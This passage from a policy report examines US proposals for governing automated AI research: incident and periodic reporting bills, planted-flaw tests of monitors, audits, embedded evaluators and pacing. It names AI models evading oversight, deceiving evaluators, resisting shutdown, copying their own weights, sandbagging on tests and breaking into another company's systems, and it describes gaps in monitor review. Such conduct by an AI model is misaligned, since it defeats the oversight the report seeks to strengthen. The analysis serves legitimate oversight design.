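CAISI would receive $84 million a year, which the institute considers a minimum. The institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184. Some staff would work inside the frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects and internal deployments. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet and could pay developers to carry out safety research. The America First Policy Institute has recommended a similar budget of $50–100 million.

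The National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI would set up a joint unit to monitor Chinese technology companies and warn officials if AI development in China posed an imminent risk. Intelligence agencies would also look for large foreign data centres and try to find out what they are used for. Any international agreement would depend on this information, because a country could otherwise hide the computing power it had promised to limit.

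CAISI's guidelines would serve as an emergency plan, setting out unacceptable levels of risk, how much human oversight automated research needs, and what should happen if a developer crossed a threshold. The government would then consider encouraging companies to move researchers and computing power out of automated research and into safety work, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. The institute calls this "pacing", and points out that AI could still advance much faster than it does today. It sees the guidelines' main value in the planning itself, so it does not ask anyone to commit to them in advance.

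Other measures would be useful whatever happened to AI research. The institute proposes a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens early. With better defences, AI could also become more capable before a slowdown was necessary.

The measures to extend the US lead fit the criteria less well. Tighter export controls would restrict American chipmakers' sales, though not AI developers. More electricity and data centres would let those developers run more research agents, which might speed up the self-improvement that the plan is meant to manage. The institute responds that a longer lead would give American companies time to put more of their computing power into safety.

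Like Winter and Bullock, the institute wants Congress to impose transparency duties on developers. Under its proposal, developers would have to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and how they intend their models to behave, and report incidents. But the institute opposes requiring them to publish data on the extent of automation, so the public would still depend on developers to volunteer figures such as Anthropic's 26%.

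### Whether preparation would come too late

Building a competent agency takes years, but Anthropic's automation figures jumped within six months. The Institute for Progress itself cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation by 2028. If AI capabilities jumped before CAISI had its staff and guidelines, the government would face an emergency without rules or expertise. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the threat is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

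Winter and Bullock reply that governments should start now because institutions are slow to build. If they wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The Institute for Progress adds that an unprepared government might respond to public pressure with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

Stricter laws could also arrive late. Most of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest bill before Congress, would not take effect for 18 months. Trump opposes binding AI rules, so the bill might not pass at all. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and incident reporting could win the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a veto. For the next two years, then, the realistic alternative to preparation may often be doing nothing.

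This reply is convincing about staff and information, but less so about the power to act. Officials who saw a dangerous acceleration coming would still need legal authority to stop it, and Congress can be slow to grant that authority. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them, and the Institute for Progress guidelines would not be binding.

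A conditional law could fill much of this gap. Congress would pass a limit now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, an approach Winter and Bullock consider promising. But lawmakers would have to choose that event in advance, with the same limited knowledge that makes the case for waiting persuasive.

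## The case for mandatory reporting

A law triggered by a specific event is useless unless the government learns that the event has happened. If an American developer handed nearly all of its research to AI agents tomorrow, no law would clearly require it to tell anyone. Supporters of mandatory reporting want to change that first. They argue that until the government knows what companies are doing, it cannot judge whether it needs to limit the pace of recursive self-improvement or ban it, let alone enforce either rule.

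Pistillo and colleagues base this argument on measures already under discussion, such as emergency plans, shutdown orders and limits on the pace of research. All of them depend on knowing who makes decisions inside a laboratory. For example, a plan for containing a dangerous system might rely on employees to raise the alarm. If AI agents ran an entire line of research, a problem could spread before any employee noticed.

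A reporting duty would not limit what a company may build, so people who disagree about limits can still support it. The figures might show a dangerous acceleration, or that automated research speeds up progress less than many people expect. Even OpenAI favours some official measurement. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would displace state rules, but it would also make CAISI the government's main body for measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

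### The limits of voluntary disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Epoch AI's list of research tasks, but nobody can compare their results. Anthropic publishes automation levels only as company-wide averages. OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed at each type of task, but success rates are weak evidence of how closely people supervise the agents. The reports that companies issue with new models describe the models but not how the companies organise their research.

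If only one company shares its automation figures, it could also attract regulation or bad publicity that its competitors escape. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, calls this a collective action problem. It suggests voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements that the government helps to arrange. A legal duty would solve the problem more directly, since every company would have to report at the same time.

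Companies can also limit what outsiders see. Redactions limited even METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive independent study so far. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped midway through the study. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

The United States has tried compulsory reporting once. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found. The Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule. The reports covered training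 runs and test results, so officials would have learned little from them about how much of the companies' research was being done by AI.

A new law could require two kinds of report. Incident reports would quickly alert officials when something had gone wrong or a model had shown a dangerous ability. Periodic reports would show gradual change, such as the rise in the share of research that AI leads.

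### Incident reports and the Moran bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. It had no cosponsors and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the secretary of commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, based on whether a model could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The act sets no minimum revenue, so it could cover a small laboratory with a powerful internal model. California's law exempts such laboratories from most of its duties.

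A covered developer would have to report:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems;
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights elsewhere;
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important computer systems;
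- capabilities that could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, when unprompted, can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer believes the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious;
- near misses in any of these categories that only luck or an outsider's actions prevented.

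The developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these things had happened. The secretary would set a shorter deadline where there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The secretary would have 48 hours after receiving such an urgent report to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, and 30 days for other reports. Evidence of autonomous AI research would therefore reach Congress within 48 hours only if it also presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

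The secretary could subpoena records and witnesses, and could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A developer that hid an incident for a month could be fined up to about $60 million. A different House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow only 72 hours for a report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* instead describes a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws.

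Moran's bill would cover many more incidents than California's SB 53, which sets a high threshold for reporting. Campaigners want California to lower that threshold because of the hacks of 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under Moran's bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within a week of discovering it, because its agents had gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. Like SB 53, the bill exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but the exemption probably would not cover this break-in.

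The provision on automated research is much weaker, mainly because of the word "unprompted". When Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, a person has asked it to. On a literal reading, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads could rise from 26% to 90% without the company having anything to report. Officials would miss the whole approach to a closed loop, because the duty would clearly apply only when a model began to improve AI systems on its own initiative, which is close to AL5, the top of the automation scale.

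The bill also bars federal, state and local authorities from using the information in a report to regulate the developer that submitted it or to bring an enforcement action against it, and nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court. These protections should encourage companies to report promptly and candidly, but they fit poorly with the idea that reports will help the government decide on stronger measures. An exception lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. This exception is probably broad enough to justify an emergency order, but it is less clear that officials could rely on a company's reports to impose a lasting limit on its research.

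In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Moran says the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly". The bill could do that for a sudden incident, but the government would need periodic reports to track gradual automation.

### What periodic reports would measure

In their September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues propose indicators for judging how likely such an explosion is, detecting its start, and understanding whether people still control the research.

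To judge how likely recursive self-improvement is, officials would need to know what limits the pace of AI research. It might be computing power, data, tasks that are hard to automate, or the months a training run takes. Officials would also need better estimates of how much more efficient AI becomes as research input grows. Those estimates require figures that only AI companies have on how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

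Officials would try to detect the start of recursive self-improvement by tracking the share of research contributions that AI systems make and the pace at which algorithms improve. If a company needs half as much computing power as it did a year ago to reach the same test score, its algorithms have become twice as efficient. A large and sustained increase in the pace of these gains would suggest that automation was accelerating progress.

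Understanding human control of AI would involve looking at how a company decides to use a research system more widely, where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how people oversee it, and what incidents have occurred.

Some of these ideas come from an earlier paper. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March, and recommended four of them as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments:

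- the extent to which AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model;
- the number and severity of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment;
- how a company divides its computing power among different research activities;
- computing costs as a share of all research spending.

Computing's share of spending is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a computing share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget and keeps the same staff, the share rises to about 89%. The increase could mean that agents have taken over work from people, or that the company has started a bigger training run. The breakdown of computing power by use would help distinguish the two, because automated research requires a lot of computing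 power to run the agents.

For this reason, the March paper recommends reading the metrics together. It defines an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by giving them better tools for checking. More AI involvement in major decisions would not be alarming on its own, but if the share of AI-written code with defects rose at the same time, the gap would probably be growing.

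The main indicators from both papers and from Apollo Research's November report would answer different questions:

| Question | Indicator | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Could progress accelerate sharply? | Spending on staff, experiments and running agents | How strongly extra research effort improves AI |
| Has it begun to accelerate? | Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether efficiency is improving faster than before |
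| How much does AI do alone? | Automation level for each type of task | Which parts of the research no longer need close direction |
| What may agents do without approval? | Computing power they can use at their own discretion | How large an experiment they could run unnoticed |
| Do people catch problems? | Share of planted flaws that get through, and time taken to fix a problem | Whether human review is keeping up |
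| Do people still decide? | List of decisions reserved for people, and share of flawed proposals they reject | Whether approval has become a formality |

### How much work people still check

Pistillo and colleagues concentrate on review and decisions because the better-known measures of automation are becoming less useful. AI already writes more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, so that share cannot rise much further. Comparisons between human and machine effort soon become absurd. When OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, the agents produced 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 88 hours. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all.

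People can check very little of this kind of output. According to Anthropic's figures, its monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in every 2,000. The monitor flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 million and 100 million, and people read at most one transcript in a million.

Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reviewers reading 50 a week would need nearly two years to get through them, and the agents might go on causing damage in the meantime. Reviewers could speed up in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but perhaps not by enough.

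The calculation also assumes that a person must read every flag, but Anthropic's monitor normally produces 20 times that number each week, and automated filtering and summarising determine which ones people see. At the usual rate, people would read only two or three of 5,000 flags. There would be no backlog, but the company would be safe only if the filter had discarded nothing important. A regulator would learn more from how often the whole system misses a real problem than from the number of unread flags.

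Pistillo and colleagues would also have companies report how long they take to respond to an agent's action, as the total of three delays: from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In the OpenAI incident in which a run continued for two and a half hours after a person began to look, the first two delays came to only 18 minutes. A quicker way to stop the run would have helped much more than faster monitoring. If the total delay rose sharply during a surge of flags, officials could take it as a sign that the company was losing control of the situation.

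### Tests with planted flaws

A company can find out how much its reviewers miss by planting flaws. An assessor might hide a backdoor (a secret way into a system) in code that an agent has written, without telling the reviewers. The miss rate is the share of planted flaws that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers catch.

Suppose an assessor plants 200 flaws. The monitors flag 180 of them, the automated filter passes 120 of those on to people, and the people recognise 100. The system's miss rate is therefore 50%, although the monitors alone caught 90% of the flaws. Because the test also shows that the monitors missed 20 flaws, the filter discarded 60 and the people overlooked 20, a regulator could tell the company to repair its filter before hiring more reviewers.

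Repeated tests would be more informative still. If the miss rate rose as agents took over more of the research, human oversight would be weakening, even though people were still in charge on paper. A company that caught all 200 flaws could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That could be a serious weakness when agents produce tens of millions of transcripts a week.

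Other industries use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to airport X-ray screens to see whether its officers spot them. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the assessor already knows, and can face sanctions if they do not take part.

Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, so it has some interest in regulators adopting the method. But the gap it identified is real, since no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not evaluated its human review extensively. Such tests would probably make oversight look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than sabotage by a highly capable model.

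The same method could show whether people exercise real judgement over major decisions. In 86% of cases in one Anthropic trial, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run or weakening the oversight of agents. Assessors could then plant flawed proposals and count how many the responsible people reject. Companies would also have to disclose any case in which an agent made a reserved decision itself.

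### Proposals for a reporting duty

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for mandatory reports on automation every quarter and after any material change. These reports would be confidential, and an annual public report would give only combined figures.

The group returned to the subject in October with a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

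Requiring companies to report after a material change would address the main weakness of a fixed schedule, which is delay. A company could hand over a whole line of research to AI in January, and a quarterly report might not reveal it until April. But the law would have to define "material", or companies could interpret it as freely as they can interpret "extensively" in California and New York.

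California may act before Congress. In November 2026, its Government Operations Agency recommended legally requiring developers to report automation levels much like those Anthropic already publishes, according to Pistillo and colleagues. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who might know what a company had left out of its reports.

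The recommendations also include a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Without the reports, the state would not know how far each company had progressed and could not set or enforce a sensible cap. The recommendations are not yet law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and any bill would probably reach Governor Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

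If several states wrote their own definitions, the figures could remain as hard to compare as they are now. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a federal task force at CAISSI to quickly write a common standard, which companies could also use for their state reports. This would be hard for the centre, which has no permanent leader. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest reporting duties for companies whose systems lead in AI research or exceed a meaningful threshold of ability, which would spare most smaller firms.

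### Averages, trade secrets and gaming

The simplest figures to report could be misleading. Suppose a company has ten research programmes of equal size, and AI agents lead all the work in one and 18% of the work in each of the others. The company-wide average is about 26%, the same as Anthropic's figure for August 2026, even though one programme is close to running without people. Pistillo and colleagues would solve this by having companies report each type of task separately and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. That seems necessary, but companies would have to reveal much more about their work.

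Developers can reasonably worry about such detail, because a breakdown of computing power might show a competitor which ideas a company considers most promising. Confidential filing would reduce the risk. Moran's bill offers a model, under which reports would be exempt from public records laws and submitting one would not waive trade secret protection. Chan and colleagues, in their March paper, suggest that governments could collect some metrics as industry-wide totals. But totals offer less protection when only a few companies report. If only two did, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own. An industry average could also hide one company that was advancing much faster than the rest. Officials would therefore need individual figures even if the public saw only totals, and they would have to protect those figures from foreign spies as well as competitors.

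Companies might also try to improve their figures without improving their oversight. A developer could have an employee click to approve each result, which might keep the work classified as AL4 when it was really AL5. It could also make its monitors less sensitive, so that they produced fewer flags and reviewers appeared to work faster. Using several indicators would make this harder. For example, a less sensitive monitor might shorten review times, but it should also let more planted flaws through.

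Companies would have less reason to manipulate their figures under a law that only required reporting, because nothing would depend on the numbers. That would change if the government used the same figures to trigger a limit such as California's proposed cap. Companies would then gain most from misreporting when officials most needed accurate figures. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want independent assessors or government officials to examine the companies' practices directly and not rely on written reports alone.

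## The case for independent evaluation before internal use

A developer can answer every question in a mandatory report honestly and still be wrong about its own models. Supporters of independent evaluation therefore want an outsider to examine the models and the research process directly, before the developer uses a powerful new model to work on its successor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons to distrust self-assessment. Developers don't fully understand the risks of what they build, and close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. A company also loses time and money if it decides that a model is unsafe, so managers may press safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they could benefit from more auditing. But developers also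 report benefits from outside testing. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute with concrete improvements to its systems.

Testing at release also comes too late to protect a successor that the model has already helped to build, because withdrawing the model would not repair any flaws it passed on. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw carried into a trained model may be undetectable, and that correcting it can require retraining.

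An assessor could be a government tester, a private auditor with a government licence, or an evaluator who works inside the company.

### Government testing

In government testing, the developer gives officials access to a model, public employees test it, and taxpayers pay. CAISI's voluntary tests work this way, and a bad result has no automatic legal consequence.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed making testing compulsory through the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The Department of Energy would run the programme, and a developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would be a reasonable host because its laboratories already handle nuclear weapons secrets.

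The bill would penalize developers for refusing to cooperate but not for bad test results. The penalties also depend on a model's release, but Congress could apply them to extensive internal use as well. The government would then control when a model could begin doing research, so it would need enough staff to test models without long delays.

### Licensed auditors and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would rely on private assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, gives the date of introduction as Thursday, 23 July 2026, which matches the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Earlier dates probably refer to the printed text, stamped 22 July, or to the pair's previous draft, the Great American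 AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers. Like California's law, it covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "very large" developer must also have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Only these companies would need an independent verification organisation. Developers in a middle tier, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would need only an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois will require.

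A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to face either kind of audit, so a laboratory with no sales would be exempt from both, much as it would be from most duties in California. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said in a statement that the thresholds spare smaller innovators needless red tape.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to submit their methods for approval and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The developer would then choose and hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose any material limit the developer placed on its work.

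The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement, because one who expected automated research to produce medical cures soon could accept more risk than one who did not.

All of these duties expressly cover internal use, which makes the bill much stronger than the state laws on automated research. But it would not require an assessment before internal use begins. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that new capabilities or changes to a model had invalidated an earlier conclusion.

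Suppose a verifier reports to a company and the under secretary on 1 March that the company is monitoring its research agents poorly. The company has until 15 March to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough. By 31 March, the company must send the under secretary its own account, including the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing these steps. But the bill does not clearly require the company to make the recommended changes, or to stop using the agents in the meantime, though the under secretary's rules might.

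The government could stop the work only in an emergency. If the verifier found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on these grounds. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

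An order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights, so a company could not evade it by using the model to generate training data for a replacement. The rule might not cover a successor that the suspended model designed but that was trained on other data, though the secretary could add that successor to the order by name.

The standard for an emergency order is hard to apply to recursive self-improvement. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending", and it uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for a single incident as California's law. A company could fully automate its AI research without any such incident impending. The secretary would have to argue that the system was about to escape control and cause harm on that scale, which could be difficult to show in advance.

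Supporters see this restraint as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that specialists would do the assessments and that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than a statute could.

The system would start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity received a licence. If both used all of that time, verification could begin about 18 months after the bill became law, with the first report up to six months later. If nobody qualified for a licence, companies would never have to hire a verifier. The bill also does little to set up the office that would run the system. It creates the under secretary's post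 in a definition, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for months, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to host such evaluators, according to Bodkin and colleagues, and Anthropic called for the government to require it. Such an evaluator could notice that a team had stopped reviewing its agents' work, or that a model had taken on a new role, long before either appeared in a report.

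These commitments are voluntary, so the company chooses which evaluators to admit and what to do about a bad finding. An evaluator who depends on continued access may hesitate to criticise. METR's review of Anthropic also showed that a company can give an evaluator access and still withhold much of the evidence from the public.

Embedding evaluators can be combined with other designs. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI staff to work inside frontier companies. The public would then pay for the evaluators, and the companies would not choose them. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could also place its staff on site.

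| Design | Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Government, by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Mainly the model, shortly before release | No automatic legal consequence |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Taxpayers | Model, code, training data and weights | No automatic ban; refusal to take part blocks release |
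| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems, including internal use | Corrective advice; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
| Embedded evaluators under current commitments | Developer | Depends on the arrangement | Daily work, with access close to an employee's | Developer decides |

### How deep an audit should go

An accurate audit can still mislead if it covers too little of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor might confirm that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, which is the model that matters for automated research. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making.

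Hardware records could reveal undisclosed research. If a company's chips performed 100 units of work last month and its records accounted for only 80, the auditor would ask about the other 20. The unexplained work might come from poor bookkeeping or a large project the company hadn't disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit:

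- **Limited:** over a few weeks or months, auditors test one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **Moderate:** over at least several months, they interview staff, inspect internal records and repeat some of the company's own tests.
- **High:** over several years, they have full access to the models and can investigate anything that concerns them.
- **Very high:** they monitor the company continuously and can detect deliberate deception.

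They recommend the limited level for frontier AI generally and, soon, the moderate level for the most advanced companies. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, so for now an audit can catch mistakes but is much less likely to expose deliberate deception.

Developers change internal models constantly, so even a moderate audit takes too long to repeat for every version. Brundage and colleagues suggest slow, thorough reviews of areas such as governance, combined with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes. An evaluator already inside the company could do those extra checks fastest. A rule requiring evaluation before internal use would probably work only if it were limited to large jumps in capability or autonomy.

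### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests whether people at a company understand the research its models do. Even a thorough evaluation of a model may not reveal this. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

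The auditors first learn how the company works, then follow its code, experiments and use of computing power. They select a piece of research, such as a change to the way the company trains its models, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people get short notice of a meeting of about 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

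At least one person must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the research process. The team must also be reasonably familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. If the team fails, the company pauses that research and any release that depends on it, including release for internal use, until the team shows that it understands. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

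A small number of audits could reveal widespread ignorance. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. One failure would not show how common the problem was, but it would justify a closer look. A three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the effort of bringing the auditors in.

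Bodkin and colleagues also studied code review in more than 2,000 open-source software repositories. By June 2026, human reviewers made 54% fewer comments per line on code without detectable AI use than in early 2024. For code with signs of AI use, the rate was 64% below the same baseline. This suggests that people are checking each line less closely, but they may not be doing less checking overall. The typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code by the end of the period, so the total number of comments may not have fallen.

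No company has tried a comprehension audit. Its one clear advantage over testing models is that a model cannot pass by hiding its abilities. But a researcher could sincerely repeat a model's false explanation, and even someone who understood a design well could miss subtle sabotage in the code.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Supporters of embedded evaluation can point to industries where government inspectors already work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. These federal employees have broad access to the site, and industry fees cover most of the commission's costs. Federal examiners also work continuously with the largest banks, and national banks pay for their own supervision.

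Both industries pay for inspection without choosing the inspector. Governments could copy that arrangement for AI by charging the largest developers a fee to fund either government evaluators or private ones assigned by an agency.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker when it comes to what inspectors check. Nuclear inspectors can check a reactor against its licence, documented design and detailed operating limits, and order or recommend action when they find a discrepancy. Frontier developers have no equivalent licence, their internal models change constantly, and no one can fully predict a model's behaviour from its design. Nuclear regulation is still a good precedent for comprehension audits, because reactor operators must pass an examination before they can run the controls.

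Bank examiners are a closer comparison because they judge how well a company manages risks that change daily, but even their methods do not transfer easily. Bodkin and colleagues note that US regulators' 2026 guidance on the models banks use excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too quickly.

Banking also shows that finding a problem doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The FRONTIER Act could allow a similar failure, because a verifier might describe a serious weakness in report after report without the risk ever becoming imminent.

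### Models that behave differently under test

A model that recognises a test may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A research model that hid its abilities could pass an evaluation and then do far more than anyone expected. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use access to a model's internal workings to look for sandbagging, and check that the model they tested is the one the company uses.

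Comparing test results with the model's ordinary work would also help. If a model failed a debugging task in a test but routinely completed harder ones for the company's researchers, something would be wrong with the test. Evaluators can't make that comparison before the model has done any work, so an evaluation completed before any internal use would lack some of the best evidence. A developer could begin with a small, closely watched trial and let the evaluator review the results before wider use. This would weaken the rule slightly but probably make the evaluation much more reliable.

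### Money and expertise

Auditors who depend on a developer for income have a reason to be lenient, and under the FRONTIER Act a developer could look for the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits by an auditor the company did not choose a strong safeguard.

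The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence. A verifier would lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to be candid. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all liability for a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct.

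Few people know enough to assess frontier research, and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would assess. A very strict view of independence would exclude them. CAISI reportedly lost a director, Collin Burns, for this reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pool their expertise through subcontracting, and the FRONTIER Act allows this. Waiting periods would also eventually let former employees work as auditors, though their knowledge might be out of date by then.

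### Leaks and redactions

Every outsider with access to a model or its research plans might leak them or become a target for spies. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few auditors inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. This is safer than sending copies elsewhere, and it would also work for embedded evaluators.

Testing can cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards at two outside testing partners. Outside testers therefore need strong security. Testing in-house would not remove the danger, since the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own evaluations.

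Developers also influence what outsiders may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* acknowledges that its testers work under confidentiality and publication terms. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions only where reasonably necessary, for example to protect trade secrets or national security, and the company would have to explain them. The under secretary would receive the full report and could review a disputed redaction within 30 days. Officials would therefore have the evidence they needed to act, but the public would have to trust their judgement about what stayed redacted.

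## The case for a speed limit on building successors

Evaluators need time to study a new model, and its developer needs time to fix any flaws before the model helps build a successor. Supporters of a speed limit want AI development to continue, but only as fast as safety work and human oversight can keep up, an approach they call "pacing".

### How pacing became a policy proposal

In June 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work fell behind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*.

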